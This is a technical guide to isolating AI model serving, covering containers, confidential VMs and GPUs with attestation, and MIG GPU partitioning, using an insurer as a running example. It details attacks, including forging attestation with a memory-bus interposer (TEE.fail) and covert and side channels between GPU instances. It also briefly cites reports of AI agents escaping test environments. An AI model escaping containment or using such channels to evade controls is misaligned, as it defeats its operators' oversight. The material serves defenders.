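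Attackers can start work on an exploit before a kernel flaw is officially announced, because Linux developers fix the kernel in public and anyone can study a change to work out what it repairs. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) reports building an exploit from a public fix before the planned date for coordinated disclosure. The fix for Copy Fail had been public for four weeks when Theori announced the flaw, and by the next day the University of Toronto was relaying reports of real attacks.

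Four named kernel privilege escalation flaws appeared in about two months: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and DirtyClone. *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* (Stanescu, 2026) describes the last of these, which the security firm JFrog detailed in late June and which lies in the same components as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. AI is probably contributing to the pace. Theori used AI-assisted analysis to find Copy Fail, and InfoQ (2026) quotes the security researcher Casey Ellis saying that the firm had turned to AI exploit development because "the math now favours it".

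The small share of flaws that attackers exploit is also an average over all kinds of software, including many flaws that are hard to use or expose nothing valuable. Copy Fail was easy to exploit and exposed something valuable. It worked reliably on most Linux systems and had a public exploit within a day. An attacker already had to be running code on the machine, which rules out most attackers for an internal service. But a host that runs strangers' plugins or model-written scripts gives attackers that access as part of its normal work. The 2026 reports of agents leaving their test environments are another reason for caution.

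Patching quickly is therefore a reasonable defence when running reviewed code, but a poor one for unreviewed code. A separate kernel provides protection from untrusted code for much of the time before a patch arrives, though the team still has to patch both the guest and the host.

### When a plain container is enough

A workload can start in a plain container if its code has been reviewed and no code can be added at run time. It can stay there if the team installs kernel and toolkit fixes within days, and if every other workload on the machine belongs to the same organisation, which could accept losing them all in the same break-in. These conditions matter because reviewed code can still contain a bug that lets an attacker in, and a kernel flaw could then expose everything else on the host.

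The insurer's policy-search tool can run in a container if it shares a machine only with other internal tools of similar sensitivity. If the insurer later adds a supplier's plugin, the plugin needs its own kernel or a separate machine.

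## Running on a confidential virtual machine and GPU, and checking its attestation

A separate kernel isolates a workload from its neighbours, but the operator can still read the workload's memory. Suppose the insurer decides that its cloud provider must not see claimants' medical letters. It moves the model server into a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with a confidential GPU, encrypts the model's weights and leaves the decryption key with a key broker. The broker releases the key only after a series of checks, so most of the security work happens before the first prompt arrives.

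### From power-on to the first prompt

The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. Small processors inside the GPU then start one another in a fixed order, checking NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware. Much of this system is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how it operates from patents, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and the traffic between driver and GPU. They found that a GPU in confidential mode hides 99.78% of its control registers, which a host would normally use to control it.

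Next, the hypervisor creates the CVM. The CPU measures the first software to load, usually the virtual machine's firmware. That firmware measures the kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for the programs it starts. A container image that the CVM downloads later is not measured unless the team has arranged for it.

The CVM and the GPU now need a private channel, because the host controls the link between them. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with firmware in the GPU. Each side sends a value computed from a secret number, and both can then calculate the same key, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the two values. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this exchange as part of the driver's normal start-up. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys produced by the exchange, which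 protect different kinds of traffic.

A key exchange alone doesn't show that the other end is a real GPU, because a hostile host could put a program there that imitates one. The real GPU therefore identifies itself with a signed attestation report, which also lists its firmware and settings. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), the signature depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacturing and never exposes to software.

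The CVM sends the GPU's report and the CPU's report on the CVM itself to a verifier, a service that compares both with expected values. NVIDIA runs one such service and maintains its list of known-good firmware measurements. The insurer has to supply the expected measurement of its own software. It should also choose who runs the verifier, since a cloud provider that controls the verifier could approve anything.

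The CVM generates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in its attestation report. If the reports pass, the key broker encrypts the model key with that public key and sends it to the CVM. The host could intercept the encrypted key but couldn't decrypt it, because only the CVM holds the private key. The CVM decrypts the model key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and copies them to the GPU.

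The claims handler can now send the first prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the CVM instead of at the provider's gateway. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. When the insurer shuts the CVM down, the system clears the GPU's state before the next customer gets the GPU.

### How data crosses to the GPU

The CPU blocks devices, including the GPU, from the CVM's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way. The encryption uses a new starting value for every message, so the same sentence looks different each time it is sent, and the receiver rejects an old message that an attacker sends again.

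Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted and that access controls protect it. On data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200, this memory sits in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to tap than a memory module in a slot.

Encryption also leaves some patterns visible. Gu and colleagues found that the host can read bookkeeping data in one of the driver's command queues, such as sequence numbers and message counts, though not the commands themselves. An operator could probably combine this data with timing to learn when the insurer's model is busy. According to their abstract, the team reported their findings to NVIDIA.

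A newer method removes the bounce buffer by using two standards. TDISP lets a CVM check a device before giving it access to protected memory, and IDE encrypts the link in hardware. The CPU, the GPU, their software and any switch between them must all support the method. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell GPUs, but in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that it was not yet shipping on their Intel and B200 system. A buyer should plan for bounce buffers unless the supplier can demonstrate the newer method.

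NVIDIA's white paper describes three ways to attach GPUs to a CVM. All of them assign whole GPUs, not MIG instances.

| Mode | GPUs in one CVM | CPU-GPU traffic | GPU-GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, on Hopper or Blackwell | One | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe, on Hopper | All eight in the server, with their four switches | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Multi-GPU, on Blackwell | Up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted |

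If the insurer spreads a model over eight Hopper GPUs, the GPUs constantly exchange unencrypted partial results over NVLink, the fast connection between them. No other customer is on these links, because one CVM has all eight GPUs. The remaining risk is that someone physically taps the links or switches. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so the insurer no longer has to trust the switches with its contents.

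Blackwell also lets a CVM use a smaller group of GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two CVMs at once on a server with eight B300s, and each could see only its own two GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes require a CVM that needs several GPUs to take every one on the machine, but given this result, that rule is probably a limit of particular software versions. However, a CVM with several GPUs on shared switches, unlike one with a single GPU, depends on a host program that sets up the connections between GPUs. No attestation report covers that program or the routes it has chosen.

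### What confidential mode costs

An early benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that confidential mode on an H100 added less than 7% overhead for most language-model requests. Newer results vary much more. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a single rented GPU for Anonym, a Mozilla company, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Verma and Drean tested servers with eight GPUs for Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026).

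| Benchmark | Hardware and software | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300s, SGLang with patches | 397-billion-parameter model, 4 to 256 requests at once | Throughput down 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, patched SGLang | 229-billion-parameter model, 2,048-token answers | Throughput down 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | Same model, 256-token answers | Throughput down 14% |
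| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | 8-billion-parameter model | Throughput down 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | Throughput down 10–17% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, standard vLLM | Four models of 26 to 35 billion parameters, heavy load | Throughput down 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, standard vLLM | Kimi K2.6, one short request at a time | Delay between tokens up 118% |
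| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | Throughput down 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s | Fine-tuning | Throughput down 18–32% |

SGLang and vLLM are widely used model servers. The companies behind all the newer benchmarks sell or use confidential computing, so it is to Tinfoil's credit that it published the worst figures. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of the fourteen settings it tested lost 2% or less. None of these benchmarks covers the third generation of the technology, which NVIDIA now advertises on its Rubin GPUs.

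Wang and colleagues report a gap of up to 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential figure. The table divides by the normal figure, like the other benchmarks. Dividing by the confidential figure is more useful for buying hardware, because a service that loses 17% of its throughput needs about 21% more capacity to make up the loss.

The results differ so much because confidential mode slows the connections to the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The speed of copying data to the same GPU fell from 55 GB per second to 11, because a CPU core has to encrypt all the data.

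Generating text moves little data but crosses the link often, because the CPU sends the GPU a long series of short jobs for each new token. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one job took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test with vLLM, about 185 submissions per step added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. A CUDA graph reduces this overhead by recording a sequence of jobs once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step this way cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times.

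Waiting can cause an even larger loss. After each step, the GPU sends the new token back to the CPU, where a scheduler prepares the next step. The scheduler can normally continue during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks it and the GPU sits idle. This caused the 34–39% loss in the table. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread and made related fixes, then tested a larger model on one GPU. The median loss across ten combinations of prompt and answer length was 1.2%. In a vLLM test, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput just by turning off asynchronous scheduling, a feature that normally makes the server faster.

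Splitting a model across GPUs adds data exchanges between them. Asad and Grunseid attribute the resulting delay to NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean found a similar fixed delay of roughly 10 microseconds per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so much of the delay probably comes from setting up each exchange. Either way, it makes sense to use no more GPUs per copy of the model than it needs. Asad and Grunseid cut their performance loss from about 3% to 1.5% by using four GPUs instead of eight, and kept 94% of the throughput.

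Faster GPUs can increase the percentage loss because they shorten the arithmetic but not the crossings. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

Some jobs consist mostly of transfers. For example, a server may move a conversation's KV cache to CPU memory to save GPU memory, then bring it back when the user returns. In one test of this by Yin and Wang, the wait for the first token rose from 405 milliseconds to 935, then fell to 413 once they turned off asynchronous scheduling. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model into a confidential B300 took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with a loader they had redesigned to use several encrypted channels at once. That difference matters to a team that restarts its servers often or needs to recover quickly from a failure.

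The insurer's assistant reads a long letter and gives a short answer, so its loss will probably be closer to the 14% row than to the 1.5% row, even with patched software. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for a single H100 and then testing with real traffic. The insurer should restart the machine between tests. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier run had left the GPU in a bad state. Slowdowns are also harder to diagnose because confidential mode turns off the GPU's profiling tools to prevent leaks.

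### What a verifier has to check

A valid signature shows only that some genuine chip signed the report. Before the broker releases a key, the verifier needs to make five checks.

| Check | What to compare | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | Both certificate chains, back to NVIDIA and to Intel or AMD, and the vendors' lists of revoked keys | A program that imitates a CPU or GPU passes |
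| Firmware and settings | Versions against a minimum, with debugging off | A genuine chip with a known flaw passes |
| Code measurement | The measured software against values the customer computed | The operator swaps in an altered model server |
| Freshness | A random number that the verifier has just sent and the report must contain | The operator reuses a report from before a change |
| Binding of GPU to CVM | Evidence that the reported GPU is the one attached to this CVM | The operator presents a report from a GPU elsewhere |

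The verifier should check settings as carefully as versions. A CVM started in debug mode can produce a genuine report while the host reads its memory, so the verifier must reject it. Other settings require judgement. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software, and did not claim that the setup was secure. The insurer has to decide in advance whether a machine without Secure Boot may receive the key.

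The code measurement causes the most routine work. Every update to the guest's kernel or the model server changes the hash, and the broker won't release the key until someone approves the new value. Forgetting this step before an urgent patch will cause an outage. Accepting any measurement would prevent this but make the attestation almost useless.

Binding is the hardest check because two companies' chips sign two separate reports. Software inside the CVM usually makes the connection. The driver exchanges keys with the GPU, and the CVM then passes on that GPU's report. The verifier can rely on this connection as long as the CPU's report proves that the CVM is running the expected software. If someone can forge the CPU's report, the verifier can't trust the connection to the GPU either.

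Even if all five checks pass, the insurer knows only what started, not how it behaves afterward. An attacker who exploits a bug in the server an hour after launch takes control of it without changing the launch measurement. An ordinary report also doesn't show where the machine is or who can open its case.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC showed in *TEE.fail* how much physical access matters. They built an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record what passes through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

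The interposer captures only encrypted data, but server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. The researchers targeted the Intel software that certifies a machine's attestation keys. When this software signs something, it first stores a table of values and then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers changed the host's kernel so that the table was stored on the memory module they were tapping, and forced the CPU to fetch each entry from memory. They recovered the secret number by matching each ciphertext the CPU read to one in the table, and needed only one signature to work out the signing key from it.

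With this key, they could forge reports for any Intel CVM. They also passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, because the forged CPU report made the connection look valid. Two applications, one of them a front end for language models, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. Both used dstack, a toolkit from Yin and Wang's employer, Phala. The team also extracted signing keys from inside a CVM on AMD's newest server chips. These chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the interposer reads the memory bus directly.

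In a white paper two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory among NVIDIA's goals. They call repeated ciphertext unacceptable on PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, so NVIDIA's design gives every message a new starting value. But Intel and AMD design the encryption for DDR memory, and it does produce repeated ciphertext. The white paper also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but that label hardly fits an interposer that a hobbyist can solder together.

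Neither Intel nor AMD accepted the attack as a flaw it had to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to protect against physical access. The vendors are right that their technical documents don't promise this protection, but Schneier is right that many customers think they are buying it, since the operator they want to keep out usually has physical access to the machines.

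Two related attacks had appeared about a month before TEE.fail, both on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap also read the memory bus passively. Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same memory, which let the attacker read and change protected data. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warned that data-centre maintenance staff could install the attack device without leaving a trace. Intel (2025) says an integrity-checking mode on its newer Xeons gives extra protection against Battering RAM. That mode wouldn't stop an attacker who only reads memory, as in TEE.fail.

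Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how current CPUs encrypt memory. The later fixes have therefore come from deployment operators. Several blockchain projects now verify that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre, or are building lists of approved CPUs.

### Rented machines and owned machines

An attacker could buy a suitable Intel machine, extract its key and use it to sign false reports, all without touching the insurer's server. An intruder with the operator's powers at the cloud provider could then start the insurer's workload in an ordinary VM and send the verifier one of these false reports. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel CPU would approve it, and the broker would release the model key. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

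For a rented machine, the most useful defence is to accept reports only from CPUs that the provider has identified as its own. Intel suggests that the platform's owner show which machines it controls through the certificates they use in attestation. An attacker would then need a key from one of those machines, which means getting into a guarded building with an interposer and controlling the host's kernel.

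At a large cloud provider, few people besides the provider could do both, which fits ANSSI's advice not to rely on a CVM against a hostile provider. That assumption is weaker for a small reseller with servers in a shared building. On a network where anyone can contribute a machine, the insurer should assume that the machine's owner can read the insurer's prompts, unless it can verify where the machine is.

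An organisation that owns its machines can make the list of approved CPUs itself and decide who enters the server room. The hospital that wants to keep its IT department away from patient records should not give people with administrator access physical access to the racks as well. TEE.fail requires both, so dividing them between two teams makes the attack much harder. Machines that come back from repair also need a physical inspection before they receive any cryptographic keys.

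When a customer owns the machine but a vendor owns the model, the vendor has to protect the weights from the customer. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for vendors that want to run proprietary models on customers' hardware without giving away the weights. The customer operates the server and has unlimited time alone with it, and the weights of a leading model are worth far more than a $1,000 interposer. Attestation will stop a curious administrator from copying the weights, but to stop a customer determined to steal them, the vendor also needs physical safeguards it can inspect and a contract it can enforce. Otherwise, it should keep its most valuable models on its own machines.

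## Dividing one GPU with Multi-Instance GPU

The insurer's confidential model server has a whole GPU to itself, which is a lot of hardware for a small model. MIG lets several workloads share one GPU. NVIDIA introduced it with the A100 in 2020 and revised it for the H100 in 2022.

### What an instance owns

Programs on an NVIDIA GPU normally take turns, each using the whole chip for a short time. MIG divides the chip so that several programs can run at once on different parts of it.

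MIG divides the hardware at every stage of the path that data takes through the GPU. The compute units, up to 132 of them on an H100, do the arithmetic, and each has a small private cache. If the data a compute unit needs isn't in that cache, the request passes through a switch called the crossbar to a much larger L2 cache. If the data isn't there either, a memory controller fetches it from the GPU's main memory. In *Behind Bars*, Gu and colleagues explain that each MIG instance has its own share of the compute units, crossbar ports, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels. According to NVIDIA, a program that crashes in one instance doesn't disturb the others.

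Gu and colleagues tested the cache separation on an H100. They filled the whole L2 cache of one instance with their own data, then read, wrote and ran jobs in the other instance, and found that this displaced none of the data. Shutting down a program, however, emptied the L2 cache of every instance on the GPU. This happens too rarely to be much use to an attacker, but it means some operations still act on the whole chip.

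All instances also share the PCIe bus to the CPU, and tenants in containers on one host share the GPU driver too.

Turning MIG on requires administrator rights and, on the A100 and A30, a GPU reset. After that, the administrator can create and remove instances without another reset. NVIDIA suggests running seven small instances for daytime requests and a single large instance for training at night. Resizing instances interrupts whatever is running in them. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* notes that an administrator can let ordinary users create and destroy instances, which is a bad idea on a machine with several tenants.

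Administrators can also split a GPU instance into "compute instances", which have separate compute units but share memory. Programs can use CUDA's functions to share GPU memory between compute instances in the same GPU instance, but not between GPU instances. Two tenants who don't trust each other therefore need separate GPU instances.

### Fitting a model into an instance

Suppose the insurer wants to run a model with 8 billion parameters on one-seventh of an 80 GB H100. The smallest instance has 10 GB of memory. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take 8 GB, which leaves about 2 GB for the KV cache. (At 16 bits the weights would take 16 GB and wouldn't fit at all.)

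The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. Assume a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

Two gigabytes then hold about 15,000 tokens. The model server also needs memory for its libraries and temporary results. If those took 1 GB, there would be room for only about 7,600 tokens, which is enough for one long medical letter with the relevant policy text, or a few short questions at the same time.

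Small instances also waste memory because each one needs its own copy of the weights. The table applies the same assumptions to other ways of dividing a GPU, again excluding runtime overhead. The B200 sizes come from NVIDIA's preliminary specifications for its eight-GPU servers.

| GPU and division | Left per instance after the weights | KV cache per instance | KV cache on the whole GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
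| H100, seven instances of 10 GB | 2 GB | 15,000 tokens | 107,000 tokens |
| H100, two instances of 40 GB | 32 GB | 244,000 tokens | 488,000 tokens |
| H100, undivided | 72 GB | 549,000 tokens | 549,000 tokens |
| B200, seven instances of 21 GB | 13 GB | 99,000 tokens | 694,000 tokens |
| B200, undivided | 172 GB | 1.3 million tokens | 1.3 million tokens |

Seven copies of the model use 56 GB of the H100's memory, so one undivided server has about five times as much memory left for conversations. Dividing an H100 this way makes little sense if all the users may share a model server. It makes more sense when the instances run different models or when each tenant has to run its own code.

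Speed falls as well. To generate each token for a single request, the GPU has to read nearly all the weights from memory. The fastest 80 GB H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, and its smallest instance gets an eighth of that, about 420 GB per second. That instance can read 8 GB of weights about 52 times a second, which limits one user to about 52 tokens per second, still faster than most people read. The actual speed will probably be lower.

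The insurer can't easily split a large model across several instances. MIG doesn't support NCCL, the library most model servers use to split a model across GPUs, and instances on different GPUs can't exchange data directly. So the model has to fit in one instance, with room for the longest conversation the service allows.

### Earlier leaks between instances

The first published attack on MIG used a part of the memory system that NVIDIA had not divided. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations. It keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that all instances on Ampere GPUs such as the A100 shared the last and largest of these buffers.

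Ordinary programs rarely use that buffer, because the smaller ones in front of it hold most of the translations they need. But an attacker's program can deliberately access enough scattered addresses to push the translations of a program in another instance out of the shared buffer. The second program can detect this because its memory accesses take longer. If the two programs cooperate, they can use these delays as a covert channel to pass a message.

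Zhang and colleagues tested the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. It carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and still carried more than 25 while the sender's tenant was training a neural network. In a preliminary test, the team also used the buffer as a side channel, and every time identified which of six machine-learning frameworks was running in another instance.

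The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but the team had heard nothing more when the paper appeared in November 2023. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has since stated that Hopper GPUs fix the TLB side channel. An organisation that still rents A100 or A30 instances shouldn't assume the fix covers those GPUs.

Other researchers have shown an attack that uses the PCIe bus. The attacker repeatedly sends data between the CPU and its own instance and times the transfers, which slow down when another tenant is using the bus. Gu and colleagues point out that this works only if the victim moves a lot of data, for instance when training a model or running one that doesn't fit in GPU memory. The attacker can therefore measure little from a server that answers requests with a model held entirely in GPU memory. Other devices on the bus also add noise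 to the measurements.

This is another reason not to choose an instance that is barely large enough. If the insurer's server runs out of GPU memory and starts moving KV caches to CPU memory, each move crosses the shared bus, and a neighbour could infer from the pattern of transfers when users leave conversations and return to them.

### How "Behind Bars" works

*Behind Bars* (Gu et al., USENIX Security 2026) attacks the L2 cache on Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA does divide this cache between instances and has said that cache side channels are mitigated there.

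The attack depends on memory barriers. A GPU may carry out memory operations in a different order from the one in the program if that is faster. When the order matters, a program issues a barrier, which makes the GPU finish earlier operations before it starts later ones. A program can issue barriers itself, but the researchers concluded that the GPU also issues them whenever the CPU starts a new job on it. (CUDA programmers call such a job a kernel, which has nothing to do with an operating system's kernel.)

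The team found the leak with NVIDIA's performance profiler. In one instance, they ran a program that did nothing but count, and used the profiler to record its requests to the L2 cache. Heavy reading and writing in a second instance made no difference. But when the second instance started many jobs in quick succession, the profiler attributed tens of thousands of extra requests to the counting program, nearly all of them memory barriers that the program had not issued. The team believes that a barrier in one instance triggers work in the L2 slices of every instance.

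An attacker usually can't run the profiler because it needs special privileges. The attack instead times an instruction that slows down when a neighbour issues barriers. Ordinary memory loads slowed down on average, but individual measurements varied too much to be useful. An undocumented load that NVIDIA uses in its libraries gave a much cleaner signal. It slowed by only 0.7% when the neighbour was starting jobs, but did so consistently. The attacker runs thousands of these loads in parallel and averages their times. The attack needs no administrator rights or data shared with the victim, and it works from the smallest 10 GB instance.

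### A covert channel at 1.57 kilobits per second

In the covert channel, the sender starts a series of GPU jobs to transmit a 1 and stays idle to transmit a 0. The receiver in the other instance times its own loads. After allowing for errors, the channel carries at most 1.57 kilobits per second.

At 1.57 kilobits per second, one megabyte (8 million bits) takes about 5,100 seconds, or 85 minutes, to transfer. The TLB channel on an A100 could move the same megabyte in a little over four minutes. At the slower rate, an attacker can't steal a model's weights, since 8 GB would take more than a year, but could steal a 4 KB medical letter in about 20 seconds and a 256-bit encryption key in less than a fifth of a second.

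The sender must be code already running in the victim's workload, such as a tampered library, and the attacker must get an instance on the same GPU. An attacker who manages both can get around network restrictions. If the insurer gives a supplier's plugin a MIG instance and blocks all its outbound connections, the plugin can still pass records to an attacker's instance on the same GPU. A plugin with no GPU access can't start GPU jobs directly, but it could in principle signal much more slowly by sending or withholding prompts to the model server.

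### Reading a model's activity from next door

The same measurements also work against a victim who isn't cooperating, because language models start jobs constantly. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, started about 19,000 jobs. The gaps between jobs depend on the model's design, so each model produces a recognisable timing pattern.

Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces for 20 language models, using varied prompts, and trained a small neural network to tell the models apart. It reached an F1 score of 94.28%, a measure that combines how often the network is right when it names a model with the share of that model's traces it identifies. Random guessing would score about 5%. The researchers had collected examples of all 20 models in advance, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could recognise a privately fine-tuned or unfamiliar model.

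Knowing the model helps an attacker choose attacks that work on it. If a service sends different kinds of questions to different models, the attacker can also infer something about the question from which model was used.

The researchers could also measure the length of an answer. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass of fairly long jobs, then generates the answer one token at a time, in many short jobs in quick succession. The attacker can see where this second phase begins and ends. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the team determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to measure. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, processes its prompt so quickly that the attacker has very little to time.

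The lengths of prompts and answers can be revealing, even though none of this exposes the text itself. A long prompt with a short answer suggests summarisation. If the insurer's assistant approves claims in two lines and explains refusals in four paragraphs, a neighbour could estimate how many claims the company refuses. A hospital, or a company with a competitor on the same GPU, might reasonably object to such a leak.

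### Limits of the attack

The token-exact result requires a batch size of one, where the server handles one request at a time. When a server processes several requests together, the attacker can see that answers of certain lengths finished, but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that a batch size of one is common on MIG because people use small instances for lightly loaded services. That is fair for a personal assistant, but the insurer's server would batch requests whenever several claims handlers used it at once, so it would leak most when use was light.

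Other tenants slow the attack but don't stop it. They add noise, since the attacker can't tell whose barriers it is detecting. With one extra tenant starting 1,000 jobs a second, the covert channel's capacity fell to 1.30 kilobits per second. With two, each starting 3,000 jobs a second, it fell to 0.77 kilobits per second, and the megabyte would take almost three hours to transfer.

The attacks depend more on the GPU generation than on the driver version. Results were the same on an H200 as on the H100. On Ampere GPUs, starting a job doesn't send barriers to other instances, so the covert channel works only if the sender issues barriers some other way, and the attacks on language models fail. But memory copies do trigger barriers on Ampere, so a program that copies data to and from the GPU very often might be exposed. Drivers from August 2024 to July 2025 all behaved alike, so a routine driver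 update probably won't fix the problem.

NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs have a stronger isolation mechanism that makes the signal harder to separate from noise. It gave them no figures and no details of any fix for Hopper, and they did not test Blackwell. With a weaker signal, an attacker may just have to measure for longer, so NVIDIA's remark doesn't prove that the leak is gone.

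The defences on Hopper all have drawbacks. A tenant can rent a second instance and have it issue barriers at random, which hides the pattern but uses up part of the GPU. Adding barriers to the model server would slow it badly. Programmers can also merge many short jobs into a few long ones, but this takes a lot of work and is difficult when the jobs come from NVIDIA's closed libraries. A CUDA graph might have a similar effect, but the GPU still runs the jobs one by one, so this defence should be tested before anyone relies on it.

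Giving each tenant a whole GPU is simpler when tenants don't want strangers to know how much they use a model, or when they run code they suspect might be sending data out.

### MIG does not work with confidential mode

A CVM that runs the 8-billion-parameter model needs one-seventh of an H100 but has to take the whole GPU, which is expensive. Combining MIG with a confidential GPU would let the CVM take only the share it needs. NVIDIA designed the second generation of MIG partly for this combination, and the product page for it advertises up to seven "secure tenants" per Blackwell GPU.

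However, the modes in the August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur all assign whole GPUs, as do those in the driver release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published the same month. The notes list dozens of functions that fail in confidential mode, including MPS, which lets several programs use one GPU at the same time, but they don't mention MIG. Gu and colleagues found no driver that supported MIG in confidential mode, so they couldn't test their attack against it.

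*Reference Implementations*, part of NVIDIA's 2026 guide to running proprietary models on customers' hardware, states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode". (CC is confidential computing, and vGPU is NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines.) The configuration checklist in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* repeats the restriction. Another page of the guide, *Limitations and Open Questions*, gives 1 June 2026 as the date of its last update. The guide's statement agrees with the error message that a user had reported on NVIDIA's forum, and is much stronger evidence.

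The guide covers the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000. It doesn't cover Rubin, which the product page lists as MIG-capable, so anyone buying Rubin for MIG should check Rubin's release notes.

Until NVIDIA supports MIG on confidential GPUs, seven customers who each need a small confidential model need seven GPUs. A single customer can't divide its own confidential GPU with MIG either, but this matters less because two of one company's models can usually share a CVM and take turns on the GPU. Sharing makes their speed less predictable, but the company's work stays secret from the operator.

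The restriction also affects which servers an organisation buys. Either all the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode or none can be, so the insurer can't keep one GPU confidential for medical letters and divide another in the same server among its development teams. It needs separate servers for the two kinds of work.

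## Serving a language model inside one organisation

The insurer's development teams want a model that answers questions about internal code and manuals. They can start with a hardened container on a GPU that the insurer owns. A separate kernel or a TEE would add little because the insurer chose the model server, the insurer's administrators may read what the developers type, and no other company uses the machine.

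### The usual starting point

The model server runs as an ordinary user, cannot change its own program files and can reach only the GPU it needs. The team downloads the weights once, checks their hash and stores them in a format that holds only numbers, because loading some older model formats can run code hidden in the file.

Some model servers accept requests from anyone who can reach them over the network, so the insurer puts a gateway in front that checks each developer's company login. The container accepts connections only from the gateway and cannot open any to the internet. An attacker who exploits a bug in the model server then has few places to send any data they find. The gateway logs each request's sender, time and length, but not its text.

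The main alternative is to pay another company to host the model, which saves the work of running GPUs but means more people could read the prompts. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique link and a working key to an empty cloud account, so anyone who used the key must have read the prompt. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos found three provider breaches this way. None of the three companies knew until Dragos told them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, then dropped three of them and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution (OpenRouter, 2026, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference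 Providers*).

This doesn't show that every hosted service leaks, or that the insurer would do better. An intruder could go unnoticed on the insurer's own servers too, but the insurer can at least inspect them and decide what they store.

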